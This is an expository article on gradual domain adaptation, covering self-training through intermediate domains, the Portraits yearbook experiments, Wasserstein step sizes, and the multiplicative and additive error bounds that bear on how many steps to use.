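# Step size, number of steps and optimal paths in gradual domain adaptation

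## How a classifier is adapted through intermediate data

Gradual domain adaptation is a family of machine learning methods for keeping a classifier accurate while its data change. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, which it learns to do from labelled examples, or inputs paired with their correct class. Its accuracy usually falls when it is used on inputs that differ from those it learned from. Sensors drift as they age, road conditions change for a self-driving car, and the neural signals that reach a brain-machine interface can shift within a day. Labelling new examples after every change is often impractical, so gradual domain adaptation relies instead on unlabelled inputs collected partway through the change.

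In gradual domain adaptation, a domain is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. The source domain has labelled data. The target domain, where the classifier has to work, has only unlabelled data, as do the intermediate domains between the two. Some intermediate domains are given, meaning that someone collected their data while the distribution was changing from source to target. Others are generated by an algorithm from source and target data. Users of the method must choose how far apart the domains should be, how many there should be and which path they should follow.

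### The yearbook photographs

The standard example comes from *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020), which gave the first theoretical analysis of the method and tested it on yearbook photographs. The photographs, known as the Portraits data, come from *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015), which collected 37,921 frontal portraits of final-year students from 115 American high schools, dated 1905 to 2013. The task is to classify each student as male or female. Ginosar and colleagues produced the reference labels with an automatic classifier and paid online workers to settle the difficult cases.

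The pictures change over the century while the task stays the same. Smiles grew much broader between the 1900s and the 1950s. Women's hair went from the finger waves of the 1930s to the bubble cuts of the 1960s and the long hair and Afros of the 1970s, while men wore suits throughout.

Kumar and colleagues put the photographs in order of year and divided them by number:

- The first 2,000, from 1905 to 1935, are the source. Half of them served for training and half for validation.
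- The next 14,000, from 1935 to 1969, are the intermediate data, without labels.
- The next 2,000, from 1969 to 1973, are the target.

The data are split by number of photographs, not by date, so the source spans thirty years and the target about four. Kumar and colleagues then divided the intermediate data into windows of 2,000 photographs, which gives seven intermediate domains.

A small neural network trained on the source labels reached 98% accuracy on other photographs from the source years, but 75% on photographs from the target years. Guessing would get about half right, so the network lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing.

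### Learning from one's own labels

Self-training is the basic operation for adapting a classifier without new labels. The current classifier assigns a label, called a pseudo-label, to every unlabelled example, and a new classifier then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct.

Training on pseudo-labels would not by itself change the old classifier, which already agrees perfectly with the labels it produced. Kumar and colleagues point to two ingredients that make the training useful. The first is regularisation, a constraint that keeps the classifier's decision boundary at a distance from the data. If most pseudo-labels are right, a boundary that must both fit them and stay clear of the data will tend to settle in the gap between the two classes as they now are. The second is the use of hard labels, which means that each pseudo-label is "male" or "female" rather than a probability.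 On Portraits, gradual self-training with both ingredients reached 82.6% accuracy in one set of runs, compared with 76.5% without regularisation and 80.1% with probabilities in place of hard labels.

Self-training depends on the pseudo-labels being mostly right initially. When the source classifier labeled the target photographs directly, about a quarter of its pseudo-labels were wrong, and repeated self-training on the target raised accuracy only from 75% to 77%.

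### Gradual self-training

Gradual self-training applies the same operation to one domain after another, so that each classifier only has to label data slightly different from what it has just learned. In the version that Kumar and colleagues ran, it goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier, h_0, on the labelled source data.
2. Take the unlabelled examples of the next domain and assign each a pseudo-label with the current classifier.
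3. Discard the 10% of examples on which the classifier is least confident.
4. Train the classifier on the remaining examples and their pseudo-labels, with regularisation. The result, h_1, replaces h_0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later domain in order, ending with the target. The last classifier, h_T, is the one to use.

Leaving aside the filter in step 3, He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, write one round as

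h_t = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)), summed over all x in S_t

where S_t is the set of unlabelled examples from domain t and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for disagreeing with the pseudo-label. True labels enter only through h_0. Any mistake that h_{t−1} makes on S_t goes into the next round of training as though it were a fact.

On Portraits the procedure raised accuracy on the target years to 84%. The unrounded results are averages over five runs, with 90% confidence intervals:

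| Method | Unlabelled photographs used | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | none | 75.3 ± 1.6% |
| Direct self-training | target only | 76.9 ± 2.1% |
| Self-training on pooled data | intermediate and target, in no order | 78.9 ± 3.0% |
| Gradual self-training | intermediate and target, in order of year | 83.8 ± 0.8% |

The comparison with pooled data is the most informative because both methods used the same photographs and the same number of rounds of self-training. The extra five points must therefore come from taking the photographs in order. The gain from direct self-training is small enough to be noise.

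Gradual self-training's lead over direct self-training shrank from seven points to about three when Kumar and colleagues trained every self-training method for 50% more passes over the data. Direct self-training rose to 80.7%, while gradual self-training stayed at 83.9%.

Later comparisons are mixed. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, report 82.6% accuracy on Portraits for gradual self-training and 87.1% for their refinement, which shifts weight smoothly from each domain to the next during training. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, used heavily compressed features of the photographs. Their source classifier reached 71.2%, direct self-training 77.4%, and gradual self-training with four intermediate domains 76.1%, so adding the intermediate steps did not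 improve on direct self-training. Their own method, which generates its intermediate domains, reached 86.4%. The absolute figures are not comparable between the two papers because the inputs and networks differ, but the 2026 results suggest that not every set of intermediate domains helps.

### How far apart two domains are

Saying that one domain differs "slightly" from the next requires a measure of distance between distributions. The theory of gradual self-training uses the Wasserstein distance, which Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe as the minimal effort needed to rearrange the mass of one distribution into the other. A transport plan π specifies, for every pair of locations x and y, how much mass π(x, y) goes from x to y. For distributions μ and ν made up of separate points, the distance is

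W_p(μ, ν) = the minimum over all plans π of ( Σ π(x, y) · |x − y|^p )^(1/p)

with p at least 1. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum. The exponent p controls how heavily long moves count. With p = 1 the distance is the average length of a move, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the average squared length.

Letting p grow without limit gives W_∞, in which only the longest move counts. The definition in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) is

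W_∞(μ, ν) = the minimum over all plans π of the largest |x − y| for which π(x, y) > 0

So W_∞ is the longest move that even the best plan cannot avoid. No W_p between the same two distributions exceeds it.

Four points on a line show the difference. Let the first distribution have a quarter of its mass at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second a quarter at each of 1, 2, 3 and 8. On a line, matching the points in order is always an optimal plan. It sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 8, so the moves have lengths 1, 1, 1 and 5. Then:

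- W_1 = (1 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 2
- W_2 = √((1 + 1 + 1 + 25) / 4) = √7 ≈ 2.65
- W_∞ = 5

Another plan leaves the points at 1, 2 and 3 in place and moves the point at 0 to 8. Its average move is also 2, so the two plans are equal under W_1. Its root-mean-square move is 4, which makes it the worse plan under W_2. Its longest move is 8.

Now suppose there are a thousand points on the line, of which 999 move by 1 and one moves by 5. W_1 falls to 1.004 and W_2 to about 1.01, but W_∞ is still 5. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, object to W_∞ because a few outliers can make it very large, or even infinite, between distributions that look nearly the same. Kumar and colleagues still use it because they limit how far individual examples move in a single step. They also measure it separately within each class and take the larger value, so that a transport plan cannot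 reduce the distance by turning photographs of men into photographs of women. The later analyses allow any p from 1 upwards and apply the distance to inputs and labels together.

### Steps, step size and path length

Given a distance between domains, a route from source to target has several measurable properties. The notation below follows Wang, Li and Zhao, with μ_0 for the source, μ_T for the target and μ_1 to μ_{T−1} for the intermediate domains.

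| Symbol | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of steps | moves from one domain to the next; there are T − 1 intermediate domains |
| n | samples per domain | unlabelled examples available at each step |
| Δ | step size | average of W_p(μ_{t−1}, μ_t) over the T steps |
| TΔ | path length | sum of the distances between consecutive domains |
| L | source-target distance | W_p(μ_0, μ_T) |

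For Portraits, seven intermediate domains make T = 8, and n is 2,000. The step size Δ is harder to obtain because, as He and colleagues observe, it involves the labels of the intermediate data, which the method lacks. Estimating it from the inputs alone requires further assumptions.

The path length is always at least L, just as a detour is never shorter than the direct road. Suppose each domain is a single point on a line, with the source at 0 and the target at 6. A route through 2 and 4 has T = 3 and Δ = 2, so its path length is 6, equal to L. A route through 3 and then 1 also has T = 3, but its steps measure 3, 2 and 5, so Δ is about 3.3 and the path length is 10. Routes of minimum length are called Wasserstein geodesics.

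On a path of fixed length, doubling the number of steps T halves the average step size Δ. When the intermediate domains are given, adding another collected domain between two others can lengthen the measured path but never shorten it.

### Why more steps are not always better

Small steps keep pseudo-labels accurate. If the photographs in one window look much like those in the previous window, the current classifier labels nearly all of them correctly, and the next classifier learns from those labels. This is a reason to choose a small Δ and hence a large T.

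Each step also adds errors. Some pseudo-labels are wrong even after a small shift, and discarding the least confident tenth removes only some of the wrong ones. The new classifier also learns from a finite sample, so it misses the best available boundary even when every pseudo-label is right. On Portraits, accuracy fell from 98% on the source years to 84% on the target after eight steps, an average loss of a little under two points per step. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which one round of self-training doubles the classifier's loss even though the data do not shift at all.

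Collected data add a further constraint because the number of samples is fixed. Dividing the 14,000 intermediate photographs into fourteen non-overlapping windows instead of seven would leave only 1,000 in each. Shorter steps therefore mean a smaller n and more sampling error at every step.

In another run on Portraits, Kumar and colleagues kept the same source but put 20,000 intermediate photographs before the target instead of 14,000, which meant eleven steps instead of eight at the same window size. Gradual self-training reached only 60.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for direct self-training and 57.4% for pooled self-training. Taking the photographs in order still helped, but none of the three methods did much better than guessing. It is hard to say how much of the poor result is due to the three extra steps, because the new target was also further from the source. The proportion of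 women in the photographs also changes over the years, while the theory assumes it stays constant.

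## How large one step can be

A classifier's pseudo-labels stay correct after a shift as long as no example crosses the decision boundary. Examples that start farther from the boundary can move farther before they cross it. Kumar and colleagues used this to derive a limit on step size and a bound on the loss each step can add.

### The margin limit

The classifiers in their analysis give each input x a score, M(x). A positive score means the label +1, a negative score means −1, and the decision boundary is where the score is zero. Regularisation limits how steep the score can be: moving an input by a distance d changes its score by at most R·d. Training then minimises the ramp loss, which for an example with true label y is

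- 1 if y·M(x) is zero or less, so that the example is on the wrong side
- 1 − y·M(x) if y·M(x) is between 0 and 1
- 0 if y·M(x) is 1 or more

An example has zero loss only if it scores at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. The score can fall by at most R per unit of distance, so such an example lies at least 1/R from the boundary. This distance is the margin. If the example moves by less than 1/R, its score cannot reach zero, so its pseudo-label is still right.

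The argument applies to each example separately, which is why the limit uses W_∞. It also applies to each step separately, so an average step size below 1/R is not enough. Short steps elsewhere on the path do not correct the wrong labels from one long step.

The user chooses R, but the data restrict the choice. Suppose the nearest examples of the two classes lie at −1 and 1 on a line. With R = 1, a boundary at 0 gives both of them zero loss. With R = 1/2, the nominal margin doubles to 2, but no classifier can give both examples a score beyond 1/2, so each has a loss of 1/2. A margin wider than the gap between the classes therefore allows longer steps but raises the loss. With no regularisation, R has no limit, the margin is zero and the theory allows no step of any size.

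### A shift too large for direct adaptation

A small example from Kumar and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a step is larger than the margin. Each domain consists of two points in the plane, with half of the data at each point, and R = 1.

| Domain | Examples labelled +1 | Examples labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

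The source classifier uses the second coordinate as its score and has zero loss on the source. In the target that coordinate has changed sign, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Self-training directly on the target does not help, because every pseudo-label is wrong. A new classifier can fit the wrong labels perfectly, for instance by using the negative of the first coordinate as its score. Its training loss is zero and its error is 100%, so nothing in the training would alert the user.

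Each point moves 4/3 between source and target, which is more than the margin of 1. The intermediate domain splits this into two steps of 2/3. After the first step, the source classifier still gives both points the right sign, although their scores have dropped to 1/3. Self-training then uses these correct labels to fit a classifier with the full margin. Any such classifier puts most of its weight on the first coordinate, which never changes, and gives both target points a score of at least 0.6 on the correct side. Gradual self-training therefore classifies both target points correctly, while direct self-training misclassifies them.

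### How much loss one step can add

Real classifiers start with some loss and learn from finite samples. For this case Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on a single step (their Theorem 3.2), under three conditions:

- The step size Δ, which is W_∞ measured within each class, is less than 1/R.
- The proportions of the two classes do not change.
- The family of classifiers is not too flexible. Its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random labels on n examples, is at most B/√n for some constant B.

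Their preprint covers linear classifiers only, while the published version, as Kumar and colleagues note, extends to any classifier whose steepness is at most R, including non-linear ones. Let α* be the lowest loss that any classifier in the family could reach on the new domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that self-training produces satisfies

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ΔR)] · old loss + α* + [4B + √(2 ln(2/δ))] / √n

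The old loss is the previous classifier's loss on the previous domain, and the last term covers sampling error. The proof of the first term has three parts:

1. An example can cross the boundary only if its score was at most ΔR before the step. Such an example already had a loss of at least 1 − ΔR. If a share q of the examples were this close, the old loss was at least q(1 − ΔR). So q, and with it the share of wrong pseudo-labels, is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ΔR.
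2. Some classifier has loss α* against the true labels of the new domain. Replacing a share q of those labels with wrong ones raises its loss by at most q, because no single example can have a loss above 1. Self-training finds a classifier that fits the pseudo-labels at least this well, apart from sampling error.
3. The loss that matters is against the true labels, not the pseudo-labels. Switching back to the true labels can add another q.

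The denominator therefore comes from examples that were already close to the boundary, and the 2 comes from paying for the wrong pseudo-labels twice, once in training and once in evaluation. (The lemma for the first part has an extra factor of 2 in the preprint's statement, but its proof does not need one.)

If the step is half a margin and the old loss is 1%, at most 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and the new loss is at most 4% plus the other two terms in the bound. For a step of nine-tenths of a margin, the bound multiplies the old loss by 20 instead of 4.

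The cap on the loss of a single example is essential, because without it a few mislabelled examples far from the boundary can dominate training. The more common hinge loss has no cap, and Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which two steps with it lead from an arbitrarily small starting loss to 100% error. Even so, they note that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to minimise.

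### The step size that minimises the bound

Over T steps the multipliers compound. If the source classifier has loss α_0, no smaller than α*, and every step has size Δ, the bound becomes

final loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ΔR)]^(T+1) · ( α_0 + [4B + √(2 ln(2T/δ))] / √n )

The starting loss is multiplied only T times. The extra power covers the α* and sampling terms added along the way.

Kumar and colleagues do not ask which step size makes this bound smallest for a path of fixed length, but the answer follows from their formula. Write x = ΔR for the step size in margins, and suppose the path is K margins long. It then takes T = K/x steps, and the logarithm of the multiplier on α_0 is

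K · ln(2 / (1 − x)) / x

This is smallest where x / (1 − x) = ln(2 / (1 − x)), which gives x ≈ 0.63. The best step is a little under two-thirds of a margin, however long the path is. With that step, each margin of distance multiplies the loss by about 15.

For a path three margins long, the multiplier splits into a part that grows with the number of steps and a part that shrinks:

| Steps, T | Step size in margins, x | 2^T | 1 / (1 − x)^T | Multiplier on the starting loss |
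|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | – | not allowed |
| 4 | 0.75 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 32 | 98 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1,024 | 35 | about 36,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | about 1 million | 26 | about 27 million |

Three steps fail because each would be exactly one margin long. Beyond five steps, shortening them further gains very little, since the shrinking part stays above e³ (about 20) while each extra step doubles the other part. The version with the power T + 1 is also smallest at five steps.

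These multipliers are very large. Classification error never exceeds the ramp loss, so the bound improves on guessing only if it is below 0.5. On the five-step path, the starting loss would have to be under 0.00016, which is equivalent to one example in 6,250 being misclassified and all the others being correctly classified outside the margin. On the ten-step path, it would have to be about one in 72,000. With a starting loss of 1%, the longest path that keeps the bound below 0.5 is about 1.4 margins, taken in two steps.

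On the five-step path, each step also multiplies the sampling errors from earlier steps by 5, so the total is 625 + 125 + 25 + 5 + 1 = 781 times the sampling error of one step. Even if the model-complexity term were zero, keeping this total below 0.5 with 95% confidence would take about 26 million unlabelled examples per domain, whereas the yearbook experiment had 2,000.

The bound gives no guarantee for the yearbook photographs at any step size. The multiplier is at least 2 per step, and so at least 256 over eight steps, which takes the source classifier's 2% error past 100%. The measured error on the target was 16%, eight times the initial error. Either the photographs are much easier than the worst case or the bound is loose. The preferred step of 0.63 margins matters only if losses multiply in this way.

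### Whether the losses really multiply

Kumar and colleagues argue that the exponential growth is real, giving a sequence of domains in which the loss doubles every two steps even with unlimited data (Example 3.4). All the data lie on a line, R = 1 and the boundary is at 0. The negative examples stay at −10. Most positive examples start at 1, but a small share α_0 sits at −0.1, just on the wrong side. A boundary at −5 would classify every domain perfectly. In the first step, a group half the size of α_0 moves from 1 to 0.5. In the second step, it crosses to −0.1, where the classifier labels it negative. Then a group twice as large makes the same two moves, and so on. According to the paper, the boundary never moves, and after 2k steps the loss is at least ½ · 2^k · α_0, up to a ceiling of one half.

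The numbers in the preprint's appendix do not produce the exponential growth in misclassified examples that it claims. While the first group is at 0.5, the boundary at 0 has a training loss of 1.15α_0, but a boundary at −0.5 has a loss of only α_0, so self-training would choose −0.5 and correct every mistake. This is easy to fix by placing the misclassified examples at −0.45 and making each new group 80% as large as the share already misclassified. The boundary at 0 then has the lowest training loss, and the misclassified share grows by a factor of 1.8 every two steps, which is still exponential but slightly slower than the paper states.

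This happens because the examples move in turn. No example in the repaired version travels further than 1.45, but a different group moves each time, and W_∞ is the longest move in each step. The path length therefore keeps growing with the number of steps, while the source-target distance stays at 1.45. If all the positive examples at 1 instead move together, first to 0.5 and then to −0.45, both steps are shorter than the margin. After the first step, the large group at 0.5 outweighs the few misclassified examples, so self-training moves the boundary to −0.5 or further left and the mistakes disappear. Self-training therefore succeeds with two long steps, although it fails with many staggered steps that take each example from the same start to the same destination.

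The example shows that losses can multiply along a path much longer than the distance between its endpoints. The table above assumes that cutting a direct path into smaller pieces also multiplies losses, but the example does not show this.

When the data do not move at all (Δ = 0), the one-step bound still gives a factor of 2 per round, or 256 after eight rounds. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the loss in this case is at most (T + 1) · α_0, or nine times the starting loss after eight rounds. Each new classifier fits its predecessor's labels at least as well as the predecessor did, so each round changes at most a share α_0 of the labels. Errors therefore add up across rounds instead of multiplying. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that also grows linearly with T for data that do move.

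### Data on which errors do not build up

In some settings, the number of steps makes no difference as long as each step is smaller than the margin. If some classifier separates the classes with a full margin in every domain, the source classifier has zero loss and the unlabelled data are unlimited, then every pseudo-label is correct and the final loss is zero. A path three margins long needs at least four such steps, but forty would work equally well.

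This depends on a starting loss of exactly zero, but the Gaussian setting in the same paper allows the classes to overlap. Each class is a round Gaussian, with one centred at μ and the other at −μ. Let m be the smallest distance from the centres to the origin along the path. Kumar and colleagues assume that the centres move by at most m/4 per step, that the first classifier is close to the best one for the source, and that unlabelled data are unlimited. Under these assumptions, self-training recovers the best possible classifier for each new domain, however many steps came before.

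Errors do not accumulate from step to step because the unlabelled data determine where the boundary belongs. A move of m/4 turns the line between the two centres by at most about 14.5 degrees, so the old boundary is still near the best new one. The new classifier minimises a loss that is lower for confident scores of either sign, and near the old boundary this loss has a single minimum, at the best new boundary. The previous classifier only has to be close enough to select that minimum, and its remaining error does not affect the new classifier. Turning the clouds through 90 degrees therefore takes at least seven steps, and using seventy would produce the same final classifier.

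The result assumes that training finds this minimum while staying near the previous classifier, which Kumar and colleagues do not prove. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) supports the mechanism with finite data, though it considers a fixed mixture of two classes, with no drift. Starting from a classifier trained on a constant number of labelled examples, self-training comes within ε of the lowest possible error using on the order of d/ε² unlabelled examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. So self-training can remove inherited errors when the data form two suitable clusters. The same paper notes that clustering methods can find the boundary of a Gaussian mixture from unlabelled data alone.

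### Robust training within a known family

Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study more generally when errors stop accumulating. They change the training step to use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a classifier to do well on the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data, instead of on the data alone. The manifold constraint restricts that worst case to a family of distributions known to contain the domains, such as pairs of Gaussian clouds.

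At each step, the method pseudo-labels the current domain and draws a ball around the result, large enough to contain the next domain. The radius has to cover both the step size Δ and the error e of the current pseudo-labels, which contributes λe. Here λ is the weight that the distance gives to a changed label. The method then trains a classifier for the worst member of the family inside the ball.

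Whether errors grow depends on what Saberi and colleagues call the compatibility function, g(r). It is an upper limit on the error that the best classifier must accept when the distribution can be any member of the family within a distance r. They prove that

next error ≤ g(2λ · current error + Δ)

The factor of 2 arises because g measures distances from the true current domain, while the method centres its ball on the pseudo-labelled version, which can be up to λe away from the true one.

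If g rises steeply, each error produces a larger one and the growth is exponential. If g(r) is at most r/(3λ) + α for some constant α, each step passes on no more than two-thirds of the error it receives. The contributions then form a convergent series, and for λ below 1 the final error is at most

3α + Δ/λ, with Δ the largest step on the path

for any number of steps. On a path of fixed length, cutting the steps finer lowers this bound towards 3α. That reverses the conclusion from the first bound, where every step beyond five made matters worse.

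For Gaussian clouds of standard deviation σ, with m again the least distance of their centres from the origin, Saberi and colleagues allow steps of up to m/3 and guarantee an error of at most e^(−m²/18σ²), regardless of T. This bound can be far above the lowest possible error, although they describe it as close to optimal. With m = 6σ the bound is about 13.5%, while the best classifier would make roughly one mistake in a billion. For shorter steps of size Δ, the proof gives an error of order e^(−(m−2Δ)²/2σ²), which is about one in 100,000 when Δ = m/10 and m is still 6σ.

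Two restrictions appear only in the appendix. The label cost λ must not be too large, and the guarantee holds only up to swapping the two classes, meaning that either the final classifier or its exact opposite has low error. Determining which one does requires at least one labelled example from the target.

With finite data, the sample needed per domain grows slowly with the number of steps. If m is at least 11σ, a sample of d · ln(T)/ε⁴ per domain keeps the error below roughly 2.4ε, however long the path. Going from ten steps to a hundred only doubles that sample. But the sample is still large, even for two clouds so far apart that they practically never overlap. With 100 dimensions, ten steps and ε = 0.05, each domain needs about 37 million examples.

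This result depends on knowing the right family of distributions. When Saberi and colleagues consider the worst case over all distributions instead of Gaussian pairs, the part of their guarantee that depends on step size becomes proportional to Δ raised to the power 1/2^T. For Δ = 0.0001, this is 0.01 after one step and 0.56 after four, so the benefit of short steps soon disappears. This weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that actual errors grow. They also extend the favourable result to a broader family of distributions that spread their mass smoothly, without isolated clumps. The final error is then of order α + Δ, where α is now the lowest error the classifiers can reach on any domain, and again does not depend on T.

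The experimental support comes from only one dataset. Saberi and colleagues rotated images of handwritten digits in four steps of 15 degrees, with 4,200 images per domain, and trained a second network to generate the worst-case shifts. Their method beat ordinary gradual self-training by eight percentage points on the last domain. It had an advantage because the second network could only apply simple geometric transformations such as rotations, which roughly matched the kind of change in the data.

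Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels is a less demanding way to limit inherited errors. Kumar and colleagues discarded the least confident tenth. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026) justify such filters theoretically in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their bound separates the errors among the accepted pseudo-labels from the penalty for ignoring the rejected inputs. A stricter filter reduces the errors but increases the penalty. Under conditions they describe as mild, both terms accumulate only logarithmically, far more slowly than the doubling at every step in the original bound.

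## What the additive error bound says about the number of steps

Wang and colleagues proved a bound in which the errors of successive steps add up instead of multiplying, and He and colleagues later published an extended version of the analysis. With T steps of average size Δ and n unlabelled examples per domain, the bound is

target loss ≤ source loss + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

O hides constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithms. The last term falls as T rises, while T/√n grows. Both papers conclude that there is a best number of steps, which could explain why moderately long sequences have worked well in practice. But if the hidden constants all equal 1, the best number of steps is also 1.

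### How much a shift can change the loss

The analysis again limits the steepness of the classifier's score to R. It also assumes that changing a score or a label by some amount changes the loss by at most ρ times that amount, which is true of the ramp loss and many others. Steps may be longer than the margin. W_p here measures the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels.

Under these assumptions, the loss of any one classifier h on two domains μ and ν satisfies

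|loss of h on μ − loss of h on ν| ≤ C · W_p(μ, ν), where C = ρ√(R² + 1)

Wang and colleagues prove this using a transport plan from μ to ν, which moves each bit of mass from an example (x, y) to an example (x′, y′). The move changes the score by at most R|x − x′|, so it changes the loss by at most ρ(R|x − x′| + |y − y′|), which is no more than C times the distance moved. Averaging over the plan with the shortest average move gives a bound of C · W_1, and W_1 is never larger than W_p.

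The lemma limits the change in loss in proportion to the distance moved. Ten steps of length 0.1 can change the loss by at most C in total, the same as one step of length 1, so the lemma gives no advantage to short steps. In the multiplicative bound, however, the limit on the loss after a step rises steeply as the step's length approaches the margin.

### What one round of self-training adds

The lemma compares the same classifier on two domains. Self-training also replaces the classifier, so Wang and colleagues need a second result, which they call the stability of self-training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new classifier's loss on the new domain differs from the old classifier's loss on the old domain by at most

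O(Δ + [ρB + √ln(1/δ)] / √n)

where Δ is the size of this step and B again measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The proof goes from the new loss to the old one in four steps:

1. The new classifier's loss on the new domain is close to its loss on the n sampled examples, apart from sampling error.
2. The new classifier agrees with the old one on every sampled example, so their losses on the sample are equal.
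3. The old classifier's loss on the sample is close to its loss on the whole new domain, again apart from sampling error.
4. By the lemma, the old classifier's loss on the new domain is within C·Δ of its loss on the old domain.

The agreement in step 2 is guaranteed if the pseudo-labels are the old classifier's exact scores and the loss is zero only when two scores match. The old classifier then fits its own labels perfectly, and any other classifier that fits them equally well must match it on the sample. But Kumar and colleagues point out that under these conditions self-training may never change the classifier.

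With hard labels and regularisation, self-training can change the classifier, but then step 2 can fail. For example, one round of self-training can double the ramp loss when the data do not shift, whereas the stability result would allow no change in the loss with no shift and unlimited data. The additive bound therefore does not hold in general for hard labels with the ramp loss, although both papers treat hard labelling as a small modification of the loss function.

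The example of exponentially growing loss, on the other hand, is compatible with additive errors. In that example the boundary never moves, so the old and new classifiers do agree. The difference comes from how the two theories measure distance. In the repaired version, each new group of examples moves 0.5 and then 0.95, and these are the step sizes under W_∞ however small the group is. Under W_1 the size of the group counts too. If 1% of the data are misclassified and the next group is 0.8%, its two moves measure 0.004 and 0.0076. The loss grows exponentially because the W_1 steps do. After eight steps the misclassified share has risen by 9.5 percentage points, from 1% to about 10.5%, while the W_1 path length is about 0.14.

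### Pooling the samples from every step

Applying the stability result T times gives

target loss ≤ source loss + O(TΔ + T/√n)

The additive bound rises with every extra step, even if the path length TΔ stays the same. Wang and colleagues thought this conflicted with earlier experiments, in which a moderately large T worked best. They looked for a more favourable bound in online learning, the theory of predictors that learn from data arriving in sequence.

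They start from a theorem by Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri about sequences whose distribution changes over time. It limits a classifier's loss on the latest domain by the sum of three parts:

- the classifier's average loss over all the domains so far
- the discrepancy, which is the most by which any classifier's loss on the latest domain can exceed its average over all of them
- sampling and complexity terms that shrink as the sequence gets longer

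The lemma takes care of the discrepancy. If the steps are equal and every domain has the same weight, the domains lie on average half a path length from the target, so the discrepancy is at most about C·TΔ/2. (The papers say that equal weights make this limit as small as possible. In fact, putting all the weight on the latest domain makes it zero. Equal weights minimise the sampling term instead.)

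In the original theorem, each domain counts as one item in the sequence. The shrinking terms are then of order 1/√T and stay the same even with unlimited data in every domain. Wang and colleagues solve this by counting each example as an item. They describe gradual self-training as a buffer that fills up one example at a time. When it holds n examples, the classifier retrains on them and the buffer is emptied. The algorithm is unchanged, but the sequence now has about nT items, so the shrinking terms become 1/√(nT). The terms of the final bound have the following meanings:

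| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Source loss | how well the first classifier does on its own domain |
| TΔ | path length, which limits how much the change in the data can raise the loss |
| T/√n | sampling error from each round of self-training, added over T rounds |
| 1/√(nT) | sampling error for the whole sequence, treated as one sample of nT examples |

He and colleagues justify the pooled term by arguing that pseudo-labels increase the effective sample size to the order of nT. However, the last classifier trains on only n examples. Earlier examples affect it only through the labels its predecessor assigns, so they are not equivalent to a larger training set.

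The proof also has a logical problem. The average loss over all domains includes the target loss, which the theorem is meant to bound. The proof uses the stacked bound for that part of the average, then adds the discrepancy and the pooled sampling terms. The final bound therefore contains the whole stacked bound plus further positive terms, so it is larger at every T. The stacked bound has no dip, and the final bound's dip at an intermediate T comes entirely from a term that the proof did not need.

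### The formula for the best number of steps

Taking the final bound as it stands, Wang and colleagues introduce Δ_max, an upper limit on the average step size, and minimise

f(T) = TΔ_max + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

The slope of f is Δ_max + 1/√n − 1/(2√n · T^(3/2)). Setting it to zero gives

T = [1 / (2(1 + Δ_max√n))]^(2/3)

which they write as Õ((1 + Δ_max√n)^(−2/3)). This balances the cost of an extra step against the fall in the pooled sampling term.

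The calculation holds Δ_max fixed while T varies, so every extra step also makes the path longer. Yet the source and target stay where they are, a distance L apart, and T steps of average size Δ_max can only connect them if TΔ_max is at least L. Wang and colleagues therefore take the larger of the two values:

T* = max{ L/Δ_max , Õ((1 + Δ_max√n)^(−2/3)) }

With the constants set to one, the balancing value of T is at most (1/2)^(2/3), or about 0.63, for any n and Δ_max. With n = 2,000 and Δ_max = 0.1, it is about 0.2. Since T must be a whole number and f rises beyond its minimum, f is lowest at T = 1. Only the limit on step size can require more steps, since it makes L/Δ_max the smallest number of steps that can reach the target.

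The additive theory gives no reason to limit the step size, because the lemma and the stability result also hold for long steps. The user therefore has to choose Δ_max for some other reason. For example, if L = 0.6 and n = 2,000, a limit of 0.1 gives six steps and a bound of 0.74 above the source loss, while a limit of 0.6 gives one step and a bound of 0.64. If the user may choose the limit, the bound is lowest when a single step covers the whole distance.

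He and colleagues infer from the formula that fewer intermediate domains are better when the average distance between consecutive domains is large. In an appendix, they replace Δ_max with the actual average step size Δ. On a path of least length, TΔ = L, so L/Δ is the number of steps in the path, and any whole number of steps satisfies the formula. They acknowledge that the exact number remains unclear, so they set aside target examples with confident pseudo-labels, run the method with different numbers of domains and keep the number that does best on those examples. This needs no target labels, but it can mislead if the confident pseudo-labels are wrong.

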